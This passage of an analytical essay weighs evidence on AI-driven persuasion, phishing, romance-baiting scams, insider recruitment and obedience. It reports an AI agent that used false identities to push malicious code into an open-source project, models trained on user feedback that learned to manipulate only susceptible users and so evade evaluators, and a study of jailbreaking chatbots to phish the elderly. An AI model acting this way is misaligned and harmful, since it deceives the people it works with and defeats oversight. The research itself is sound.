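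The options in the DeepMind experiments were a matter of taste or politics, and a person could reasonably have chosen either. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants decisions in which some options were plainly worse for them. The decisions were financial or concerned emotional difficulties such as low self-esteem or pressure from friends. People who talked to a manipulative agent were significantly more likely to shift towards the harmful options, and away from the best one, than those who talked to a neutral agent. Getting someone to choose a harmful option is closer to what a manipulator wants than getting them to donate to Save the Children. But the decisions were hypothetical, and someone may accept bad advice more readily when following it has no real consequences.

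### Getting the conversation in the first place

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. If r is the chance that someone receives the argument and a is the chance that they then accept it, the success rate is

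r × a.

Paying participants brings r close to 1, so the experiment measures a. If only 2% of the strangers a campaign contacts would type with a bot for 14 minutes, and 48% of the opponents among them were persuaded, the campaign would convert about 1% of the opponents it contacted. People who reply might also be more open to argument than those who ignore the message, so the laboratory's 48% may be too generous.

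Comparisons with advertising have the same problem. David Rand was also part of a team that built a chatbot to turn Kamala Harris supporters into Donald Trump supporters, and the reverse, some months before the 2024 election. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he estimates that conversations of about six minutes had "maybe three to four times" the effect of a standard political ad. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column, reports that chatbots are ten times as effective as television ads and other traditional media. Both figures compare people who received one message with people who received the other. But an ad can also reach people who wouldn't agree to a conversation, and an ad with a quarter of the effect does more in total if it reaches five times as many people.

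The column estimates that a campaign could run such bots for around $50,000 in computing costs, but would have trouble getting voters to talk to them at length. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint about AI and online information, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

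Linch accepts that models beat experts in the laboratory but puts their overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. Linch argues that the visible effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory are too small to justify a higher estimate, and that these effects should count for more than contrived experiments. Linch also objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

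Part of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. Linch includes building relationships, attracting attention and even inventing religions, none of which a 14-minute chat about a policy proposal can test. The first version of the Hackenburg paper made a sweeping claim about its narrower task, concluding that AI was more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*). The revised version refers only to the experts tested. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude models were among the winners.

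Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of what the sceptics say. They list the difficulty of reaching people and holding their attention among the possible barriers, and add that experienced salespeople or trusted friends might do better than the strangers they recruited. But they reject the idea that participants were merely saying what the researchers wanted to hear, since an effect still detectable months later would be hard to explain that way. This is a good reply about opinions, but it doesn't help with donations, because the effect on those had disappeared.

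The lack of visible effects would be stronger evidence if many people had tried hard to produce them. Small effects on the public could mean that models persuade poorly outside a survey, that few voters answer a bot, or that hardly anyone has used one seriously yet. A campaign fails if 98% of people ignore it, but an attacker with a single target needs only that person to reply, and can try another approach if the first goes unanswered. The low average value of r is much less reassuring in that case, though the target may be someone who never replies.

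One experiment took place outside the laboratory, without the consent of the people involved. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black opponent of Black Lives Matter, among others. According to Linch, its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had people rate its written arguments against those of forum users. The two tests differ in too many other ways to show that the false identities caused the gap. The percentile also compares the accounts only with other users, so it doesn't show what share of readers changed their minds, and the people they argued with had asked for an argument.

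## Phishing and impersonation aimed at a named person

A phishing email can work without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a nurse gets an email, apparently from her hospital's personnel office, about a change to the vacation policy. Opening the link to check her days off would be sensible if the email were genuine, so a fake one can succeed by getting her to do what she would normally do. The fraudster only needs her to believe, for a few seconds, something she has no reason to dispute, whereas a chatbot arguing about politics has to persuade an opponent to change sides.

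Suspicion has a price as well. Let π be the chance that such a message is genuine, b the benefit of acting on a genuine one, and h the harm from acting on a fake. Clicking makes sense as long as

π·b > (1 − π)·h.

If 99 out of 100 notices about vacation are genuine, the harm from opening the fake one has to be more than 99 times the benefit of opening a genuine one before she should leave them all unopened. The harm may well be that large if the hospital loses its patient records, but most of it falls on other people. Careful reading doesn't always help either. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, observe that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

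### A well-made email against ordinary spam

Their experiment is two years old, but it compared several kinds of email under the same conditions. The 101 participants, recruited in and around universities, had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" for a $5 gift card or donation, and had stated their affiliation and field. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of four groups:

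| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam mentioning a research seminar | 12% |
| One offer of research jobs by human experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| A separate email for each person by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on a web search | 54% |
| The same, with a human correcting the model's work | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, 54% means 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could be about 35% to 70%. The difference from 12% is too large to be luck, but it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. The control email began as spam that many email programs blocked, and the researchers toned it down until it got through. The model's emails could mention a person's own papers and projects, but they got no more clicks than the experts' email, which made a general offer that wasn't tailored to individuals. A plausible offer of a research job seems to have been enough to get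 students to click.

The search software found accurate and useful information about 88% of people and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent about 23 minutes per target collecting information and 10 writing the email. The software did both for about 4 cents per target, after an estimated 260 hours of development worth $16,120. At the American wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, 34 minutes of manual work costs almost $20, so the software becomes cheaper after a little over 800 targets. For a single target, manual work is far cheaper unless the software already exists.

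Clicks alone earn nothing. Heiding and colleagues had no data on criminals, so they borrowed a figure from legitimate marketing and assumed that 2.35% of clicks bring in money, at $136 each. On those assumptions, each paying victim would cost about $1,500 by hand and $4 by software, excluding development costs. The comparison overstates the cost of the human experts' work, because it counts half an hour for every target even though the whole group received the same email. Spread over 25 people, that half hour costs about 70 cents per target, but the email can be reused only for other students who might want a research job.

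### Details that fit and details that don't

A later test on older people had a much lower success rate. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent one to three chatbot-written emails to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, five of the nine different emails drew clicks.

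These results do not show that the elderly are harder to fool than students. The emails targeted seniors in general, with offers such as free coffee at a charity event, and there was no human-written version for comparison. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within days, which Heiding and Lermen suspect made them more cautious. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

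*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites further support for the finding that models write as well as experts. In a study of 9,000 people at a large university, emails that a model wrote and that came from within the university were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested how much personal details add to phishing emails. They asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, and the name of a coworker and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each worker eight phishing emails, using between one and four levels of this information. Each additional level made the emails about 2.4 points more convincing out of 100 and raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level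 to the highest.

The participants knew that every message was fake, so they reported what they would do rather than actually clicking. Their explanations are more informative. They found a message credible when its details matched their routine, and less credible when details were wrong or vague or the request came through an unusual channel. In the tailoring example, the charity had to guess right more than half the time for tailoring to help, assuming a wrong guess lost as much as a right one gained. Software that is right 88% of the time easily exceeds that threshold, but a single wrong detail can put a chosen target on guard.

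*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails based on public social media data and had a similar result. Among 35 model-written emails, readers were less suspicious of those they found more personal (a correlation of −0.49) and of those with a more credible sender (−0.44). But an email that seems personal may also be better in other ways, and this study also measured ratings rather than behavior.

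### Whose name is on the message

A personal detail works best when it comes from somebody who would know it. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants found messages from a named person who mentioned their coworker more convincing than messages from a department, and more of them said they would click. GPT-4o chose the senders, so other differences between the emails may explain this result.

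Impersonating someone in authority can disrupt an organisation even in an exercise. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) planned a fake CEO fraud message, in which the attacker poses as the head of the firm. The message caused so much confusion among staff that the company cancelled it.

The sender was also the most common reason for suspicion in the 2024 experiment, because the researchers had to use their own internet domain. On the telephone, a convincing copy of a relative's or boss's voice could remove that clue, and the listener would have less time to think. But the success rates in this section all come from email, so they are weak evidence of how often such calls work.

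### Eight emails to the same people

To find out what persistence adds, someone has to keep trying the same people. The hospital system that Ho and colleagues studied did this, and so did Lain's company, a firm with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Both sent simulated phishing emails to their staff as part of a security programme:

| | Hospital system | Company |
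|---|---|---|
| Employees tested | 19,789 | 14,733 |
| Duration | 8 months | 15 months |
| Clicks per email | about 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Clicked at least once | 56% | 32% |
| Clicked at least twice | 26% | 10% |
| Never clicked | 44% | 68% |

About a quarter of the company's employees also took a dangerous step at least once, such as submitting a password or enabling a macro (a small program inside a document). Nobody checked whether the passwords were real, so some of these people may have entered made-up ones.

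Much of the difference between the two employers is probably due to warnings. At the company, a third of the employees saw the emails without a warning, while the others saw a note at the top saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees clicked on about 10% of the emails without the note, not far below the hospital's average, and on between 3% and 4% of those with it. A note that listed reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better than a short one. The warnings may have looked more effective than they are, because the company put them only on its own fake emails. Employees could learn that a warning meant the email was malicious, which would be less true if warnings also appeared on legitimate mail.

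Training achieved much less. Four groups of hospital employees saw some kind of lesson whenever they clicked a phishing link, and a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees spent no more than ten seconds on over half of the lessons, and they completed only 24% of all lessons.

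People who finished an interactive lesson were later about 19% less likely to click than those who abandoned one, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. At the company, training seems to have increased repeat clicking. Half of the employees saw a training page after falling for an email, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Lain and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is a false sense of security, since 43% of survey respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

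At the hospital, the choice of lure, the story that the email tells, mattered far more than training. A notice about vacation policy caught between 30% and 32% of each trained group and 31% of the control group. A notice about the dress code caught almost as many people, 28%. An HR theme alone doesn't explain the vacation notice's success, because an email about enrolling for benefits caught under 8%. The weakest lure was a message about a suspended Outlook account, a familiar kind of phishing.

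Heiding and Lermen note that attackers can test emails on small groups first. An attacker who wants one particular person therefore doesn't have to learn which lures work well by trying them on that person, and part of the cost per target would be shared across targets.

### The people who never clicked

The 68% at the company and the 44% at the hospital include many people who are not immune to phishing, as the company's data show. The company assigned the warnings at random, so each group should have contained about the same share of immune people. Even if every click came from a different person, at most 29% of people with the short warning clicked, and at most 26% of those with the detailed warning. The remaining clickers must have been in the group without warnings, so at least 41% of that group clicked. Therefore, at least 12 in every 100 people with the short warning avoided clicking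 only because of a sentence at the top of the email.

The record also depends heavily on which lures the testers chose. If the hospital's employees were all alike, its eight most widely sent emails would together have caught about 66% of them. Without the vacation notice, the other seven would have caught 51%, and the share of employees who looked immune would have risen from about a third to about a half. Ho and colleagues report that hundreds of the real employees who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

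People do differ in susceptibility, though. At the company, 32% of employees clicked at least once and 10% at least twice. If everyone had been equally susceptible, apart from the effect of the warnings, those figures would have been about 35% and 8%, so the clicks were somewhat concentrated among fewer people. As at the hospital, eight emails are too few to tell whether a quarter of the workforce is immune or nobody is.

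Psychologists have not found a trait that reliably identifies the people who are supposedly immune to phishing. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tornblad and colleagues examined 32 possible predictors of falling for phishing and found no single strong one, although combinations such as impulsivity, trust and low awareness tend to make people more vulnerable.

Some of those who never clicked had not judged the emails. A click rate depends both on how many people read an email and on how many of those readers fall for it. An email that half of the staff read and a quarter of the readers fall for has the same click rate, 12.5%, as one that everybody reads and an eighth fall for. In the 2024 experiment, only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Some of the other 41 may not have looked at their email, so the success rate among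 readers could be well above 54%. Dividing the about 44 who clicked by the 60 gives 73%, but this overstates the attacker's success because anyone who clicked automatically counted among the 60.

The company recorded reports of suspicious emails, which come closer to measuring detection. Its employees reported about 9% of the fake emails and clicked on about 6%. They did neither with the remaining 85% or so, and the company did not record whether they had opened those emails. Some employees will have recognised the fraud and deleted the email without reporting it, and others will have been on holiday. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, more personal detail made people who didn't intend to click more likely to delete a message and less likely to report it. If people behave the same way at work, the security department will hear less about attacks aimed at individuals.

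Reports are an imperfect sign of good judgement too. About half of the real emails that the company's employees reported were harmless. Among people who saw no training page, 6% of those who took the dangerous step reported the email immediately after, which may limit the damage but comes too late to count as resistance. Someone who never opened any of the eight emails has the same clean record as someone who recognised them all as phishing, but may be much easier to deceive by telephone.

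## Long campaigns against one person, and how attackers choose whom to try

Some fraudsters spend months on one person, whereas a phishing email gets a few seconds of its target's attention. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) describes investment frauds in which a stranger slowly builds credibility or a relationship, gets the target to transfer large sums, and then vanishes along with the trading platform. The common name, "pig butchering", translates a Chinese phrase about fattening a pig for slaughter. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues call these frauds "romance baiting" in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) because they find "pig butchering" dehumanising.

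*Anansi* (2026), a paper on job scams, cites FBI figures showing that victims of these frauds lost over $5.8 billion in 2024. By July 2025 the FBI had referred 64 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention. These figures cover people who paid, not those who stopped replying after the second message, so they don't show that a patient attacker can break down almost anyone. Fraudsters work hard to tell the two groups apart early.

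### Weeks of conversation before the first request

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. Their accounts agree on the order of events and on who does what:

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
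|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mass first messages, then questions about job, family and investments | Low-level workers |
| Isolation | A move to a private messaging app | Low-level workers |
| Trust | Weeks or months of daily messages from a wealthy, attractive persona | Low-level workers |
| Request | A first investment on a fake platform, which shows early gains | Senior specialists |
| Escalation | Larger and more urgent deposits, then invented fees for withdrawals | Senior specialists |

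In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the stages before the request. The remaining 13%, about 40 people, took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Workers spend 12 to 16 hours a day sending messages, according to Fortune (2025). *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a 197-acre site.

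Each worker keeps dozens of conversations going at once. If a worker on a 14-hour shift has 30 conversations, each target gets 28 minutes a day, or about 20 hours over six weeks. By contrast, Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write a phishing email by hand for a named person. The materials cost little. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a trading website sells for a little over $200, and the fraudsters can use it on every target. Conversation therefore takes most of the resources spent on each target, so it matters which targets can be dropped early and whether a machine can do the talking.

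Isolating a target takes little work and removes people who might notice the fraud. Suppose she has two friends who would each recognise the fraud half the time. If she tells both, the chance that neither warns her is 25%, so persuading her to keep quiet makes the fraud four times as likely to survive. Moving the conversation to a private app also avoids the dating site's fraud checks.

When the request comes, a careful target may test the platform by investing a little and withdrawing it. The fraudsters often let the withdrawal go through. This costs them some money, but it makes the platform look legitimate, and the target may now be more confident than someone who never thought to check.

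Starting small may also make people more willing to agree to something bigger. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In meta-analyses, the correlation between a small first request and later compliance is about 0.15 to 0.17. If half of all people comply and half get the small request first, roughly 58% comply after a small request and 42% without one. In one of these meta-analyses, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. The experiments involve strangers asking for minor favours, though, and someone who has already deposited $5,000 has a separate reason to pay a $500 "release fee", which is to get the deposit back.

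### How much of the talking a model can do

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed after that said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% mentioned experiments with automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody reported a model that handled the whole trust stage alone. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than model output, though that advantage shrinks as model prices fall.

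OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose accounts the company banned. The network's members used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents. They may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. They also used it to record workers' debts and disciplinary fines and to advertise for new "chatters", so the network still depended on people. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so a group that ran an open model on its own computers would not appear in such a report.

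The 87% is the share of staff whose work consists of scripted conversation. It doesn't show that a model could replace them and keep as many targets engaged. To test this, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a member of the university with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that made typing errors, paused before answering and went offline at night. Both tried to befriend the volunteer, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

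The model got 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, while the human got 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the model more (P = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. When the model forgot someone's name, an apology for being forgetful was enough to satisfy them.

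Six more people installed the model's app than the human's. Every volunteer talked to both partners, so the comparison depends on the people who installed only one of the two apps. In the case most favourable to the model, six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If even one person installed only the human's app, that probability rises to about 7%. The productivity tool the model recommended may also simply have been more appealing than the puzzle game the human recommended.

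Gressel and colleagues also acknowledge that the human partners were not experienced fraudsters. The volunteers had instructions to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many targets of a real scam would have left in the first hour. The trial is decent evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week without revealing that it was an AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would hand over money, because installing a free app risks very little, and about twelve of the 22 people still didn't install it for the more successful partner.

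Insiders did not expect machines to take over the final stage soon. It is short and occupies few people, so automating it would save little. It also requires improvisation when the target resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

### Why an implausible message can pay

Fraudsters can save effort by talking to fewer people. Insiders described dropping people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that a fraudster can screen some people out before a conversation starts by sending a first message so implausible that most people ignore it.

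In Herley's model, a population of N people contains a share d who are viable, meaning that they would pay in the end. Each viable person whom the fraudster pursues brings a net gain G, and everyone else he pursues costs him C in wasted effort. If he pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, his profit is

N × (d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C).

In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 people are viable targets. Each victim brings the attacker $2,000, and each wasted pursuit costs $20, perhaps for a few hours of correspondence with somebody who backs out. A credible message draws replies from 90 of the viable people and 4,995 of the others. An implausible message, such as one about a prince whose millions are frozen, draws replies from 50 of the viable people and about 500 of the others.

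| Whom the fraudster pursues | Viable | Others | Profit at $20 per wasted pursuit | Profit at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who answer the credible message | 90 | 4,995 | $80,100 | $179,001 |
| Those who answer the implausible message | 50 | 500 | $90,000 | $99,900 |
| Everybody | 100 | 99,900 | −$1,798,000 | $180,020 |

When each wasted pursuit costs $20, the implausible message earns more even though it finds 40 fewer victims than the credible one. Those 40 would have brought in $80,000, but reaching them means corresponding with 4,495 more people who never pay, which costs $89,900. The two messages earn the same when a wasted pursuit costs about $17.80. At 20 cents, the credible message earns far more and screening is barely worthwhile.

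If a model can write the replies, we should therefore expect fraudsters to send more believable messages and pursue less promising targets. The 40 people in the example had escaped because it wasn't worth finding them, not because they were resistant to the fraud.

The evidence for Herley's answer to the question in his paper's title is weak. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on how often each kind of email succeeds. Perhaps beginners copy an old format because they lack the means for anything better, while a few skilled fraudsters earn more with other stories. Counting the emails can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that many emails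 will mention Nigeria. Staff at the compounds have described screening people, which is better evidence that fraudsters do it, but their accounts don't show that anyone makes a message implausible on purpose.

Screening becomes harder as viable people become rarer. Herley considers a fraudster who, given one viable and one non-viable person, can tell which is which 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses from a failure. His most profitable strategy pursues 82% of the viable people when one person in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24. The fraudster also needs many past victims to learn what a viable person looks like, and he has few when viable people are rare.

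Herley also shows that the low number of victims is compatible with the popular view that everyone is vulnerable to something. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 different frauds each work on one person in 10,000, so that everyone would fall for exactly one. With the same quality of screening and a gain of 20 times the cost, a fraudster would profit most by pursuing fewer than 1% of these people with the fraud that would work on them.

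Defenders can pose as victims to exploit the fraudster's dependence on screening. This defence is much weaker when a machine does the pursuing, because each wasted pursuit costs the fraudster less. In the invented example, about 4,500 decoys would wipe out the profit from the implausible message at $20 per wasted pursuit, but at 20 cents it would take almost 500,000.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models decoys that do more damage. These AI agents play along until the fraudster reveals the bank account meant to receive the money, then report the account so that he has to replace it. The fraudster loses accounts if he trusts everyone, but drops real victims if he is too suspicious. In the simulations, fraud becomes unprofitable once the share of decoys is high enough, and decoys gain the advantage when both sides improve at the same pace.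 These results depend on the skills and costs the researchers assumed for each side, and fraudsters may adapt in ways the model leaves out.

Screening also distorts what fraudsters learn about people. In the invented example, about 9% of those who answer the implausible message eventually pay. Among those who have stayed for weeks and passed every test, the share may be close to 100%. A senior specialist who meets only the targets passed on by junior workers could come to believe that nearly everyone can be manipulated, because those who can't be manipulated have already dropped out. The same problem affects religious recruiters who judge their methods by the converts who stay.

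### Spies who came by themselves

An intelligence service wants somebody with access to particular secrets, so it can't just take whoever replies. It can spend years on one official. If long, expensive campaigns reliably worked on chosen people, one might expect most spies to have been recruited this way.

The large majority of American spies whose cases became known started spying on their own initiative, usually by contacting representatives of a foreign country. Foreign intelligence agents recruited fewer than a fourth of them, and relatives and friends brought in some others. *Espionage*, an older counterintelligence text, summarises these data from PERSEREC, a research centre of the American defence department.

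A volunteer spy already has access and a motive, and he has taken the first risk himself, so the intelligence service only has to find out whether he is a decoy. When a service tries to recruit strangers, it also has to spend effort on approaches that fail.

These figures don't give a success rate for recruitment because they leave out everyone who refused. A service that recruited 20 people may have approached 40 or 2,000, for a success rate of 50% or 1%. Known cases may also be a biased sample, since a volunteer who walks into an embassy may be easier to catch than an official whom a professional has cultivated for years. If so, the true share of spies who were recruited would be higher than in these figures. The data do show that a large number of successful spies doesn't imply a large number of successful campaigns against chosen people.

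### Two software maintainers

Campaigns against one person are easier to see in open-source software, because much of the contact is public. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but a maintainer decides which changes to accept. An attacker who wants to alter a particular program therefore has to get past that program's maintainer.

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes to xz, a compression tool that is part of many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had led the project since it began. CyberScoop reports that a few months later two more personas appeared on the mailing list, complained about the lack of updates and pressed for a new maintainer. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, according to The Intercept (2024), could then add code without anyone else's approval. Tan then added a backdoor, in the older sense of a secret way into a computer.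 The backdoor became public on 29 March 2024. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the social side of the attack back to late 2021, so the campaign took about 29 months.

The second case lasted only a few days. The *Incident Report* published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes an AI agent that was supposed to solve a security exercise. The agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. The institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the test, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

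The 29-month campaign succeeded and the three-day one failed, but two cases can't show whether effort made the difference, because other things differed too. Collin may have been more overworked than the other maintainer, or the agent's code may have looked more suspicious. Tan's early fixes also gave Collin a good reason to trust Tan, since open-source projects normally promote people who have done useful work. The later request was for a role that Tan appeared to have earned, whereas the agent asked a stranger to approve a specific piece of code.

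The xz case also does not show that Collin was a chosen person in the strict sense. The attackers may have searched hundreds of widely used projects for one with a single tired maintainer, which would be selection of the kind Herley describes, or they may have tried several at once and succeeded with one. In either case, we would learn less from their success about what would have happened if they had wanted only one specific project. The refusal in the second case is equally limited evidence. Someone who rejects a stranger's code in July might accept it from a colleague of two years, and an agent could sustain such a collaboration with far less human labour than Tan's campaign presumably took.

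### When training does the selecting

A system can also learn to pick out susceptible people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive reactions from users simulated by another model. The models learned to win approval through manipulation, such as encouraging a user's harmful habits. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly towards the rest.

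This makes the behaviour hard to find. An evaluator who tested such a model on 50 random users would have a 36% chance of meeting none of the susceptible 2%. The models were small by today's standards, and simulated users may signal their weaknesses more clearly than real people do. But a similar pressure exists in deployed models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too much. The company thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. GPT-4o became more agreeable towards people in general, and the episode is not evidence that it singled out vulnerable users.

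Excessive agreement may be most dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots. The chatbots had often agreed that the user had made a great discovery or was the victim of a conspiracy. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time.

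Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something closer to the chatbot's own contribution. They used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. This rate does not give the share of users affected, because a person can have hundreds of conversations and the dangerous ones may be concentrated among a few people. It also covers only potential distortion, because the classifier judged what was said in the chat without knowing what the person believed or did afterwards.

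Neither figure shows how many delusions chatbots cause. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will become psychotic in any year whether or not they use a chatbot, and someone in a manic phase who can't sleep may well type to one all night. The illness would then have caused the conversation. A chatbot might also make an existing delusion more elaborate, or keep the person from telling a friend who would have doubted it. A transcript that shows a chatbot agreeing with a delusion doesn't show what the same person would have believed a month later without the chatbot.

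To estimate the effect of heavy chatbot use on psychosis, researchers would have to compare new cases among heavy users and similar people who rarely use chatbots, and they would need to know who was already becoming ill. Randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable model would be a better test, but nobody could ethically give the more agreeable one to people at high risk. Even a reliable estimate of how often chatbots cause psychosis would describe people who chose to spend their nights talking to one, not an attacker's chosen target, who might end the conversation after five minutes.

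## How many people hold out under the strongest pressure

Fraudsters and recruiters seldom record who turned them down, so nobody can tell from their successes how many people held out. Psychologists have occasionally put everyone in a sample under strong pressure and counted the refusals. The most famous of these studies are the obedience experiments Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University.

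### From 1 in 40 to 37 in 40

Milgram told his volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each acted as a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer and raise the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, the learner cried out from the next room, and if the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him to continue. Of 40 men, 25 went to the maximum of 450 volts, and the other 15 (37.5%) refused at some point.

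The baseline was only one of 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled the results of all of them. In 21 versions, obeying meant going to 450 volts, and 323 of 740 participants (44%) did so. The rate depended heavily on the arrangement:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
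| The participants were women | 26 of 40 |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and the participant carried on alone | 9 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refused first | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The last row is close to a control group, since nobody told those participants to raise the voltage. Almost none of them wanted to hurt the learner badly, so the orders must account for most of the 25 in the baseline. Differences between people can hardly explain a range from 2.5% to 92.5%, because Milgram recruited ordinary members of the public throughout. The result barely changed when he recruited women instead of men and kept everything else the same.

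An attacker who can't change a target's character may still be able to change what the target has to do personally, who is in the room, and whether anyone else has refused. Fraudsters do something similar when they move a conversation to a private app, away from friends who might object.

In every version, though, at least one participant stopped before 450 volts. Even when someone else gave the shocks, three of 40 refused to go on. The only versions in which everyone obeyed were the two that Haslam and colleagues left out of their total, where obeying meant stopping early and all 40 participants stopped.

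Groups of this size can't show whether a few people would refuse in every situation. Even if all 40 men had gone to the maximum, as many as 7% of the population could still be people who would refuse. Each man took part in only one version, so we also don't know whether the three who refused the experimenter would have given in to someone else, such as their own boss. The pressure varied even within a version. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard phrases he was supposed to use on people who hesitated.

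Researchers could not repeat the full experiment today for ethical reasons. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) ran a shortened version with 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts, when participants first heard the learner protest. Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) reports that 70% were ready to continue past this point, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's participants. Of those who continued in Milgram's experiment, 79% went to the end. If the same share of Burger's had done so, about 55% of his participants would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% in the version he copied. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference.

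The estimate rests on the behaviour of 33 people in the 1960s, and people today might change their minds more readily at 300 volts. Elms (2016), who had worked on the original experiments, objects in *Obedience Lite* that Burger removed much of the stress that made their results so interesting. The objection seems right for this question, because a procedure that ends at the first protest can't show who holds out under the strongest pressure.

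In the version Burger copied, 14 of Milgram's 40 participants refused, seven of them by 150 volts and the other seven over the remaining 20 steps. Perhaps it is easier to ignore a protest after ignoring the first one, or perhaps most of the people likely to refuse had already stopped by then, but the counts alone can't show which.

### Whether the participants believed it

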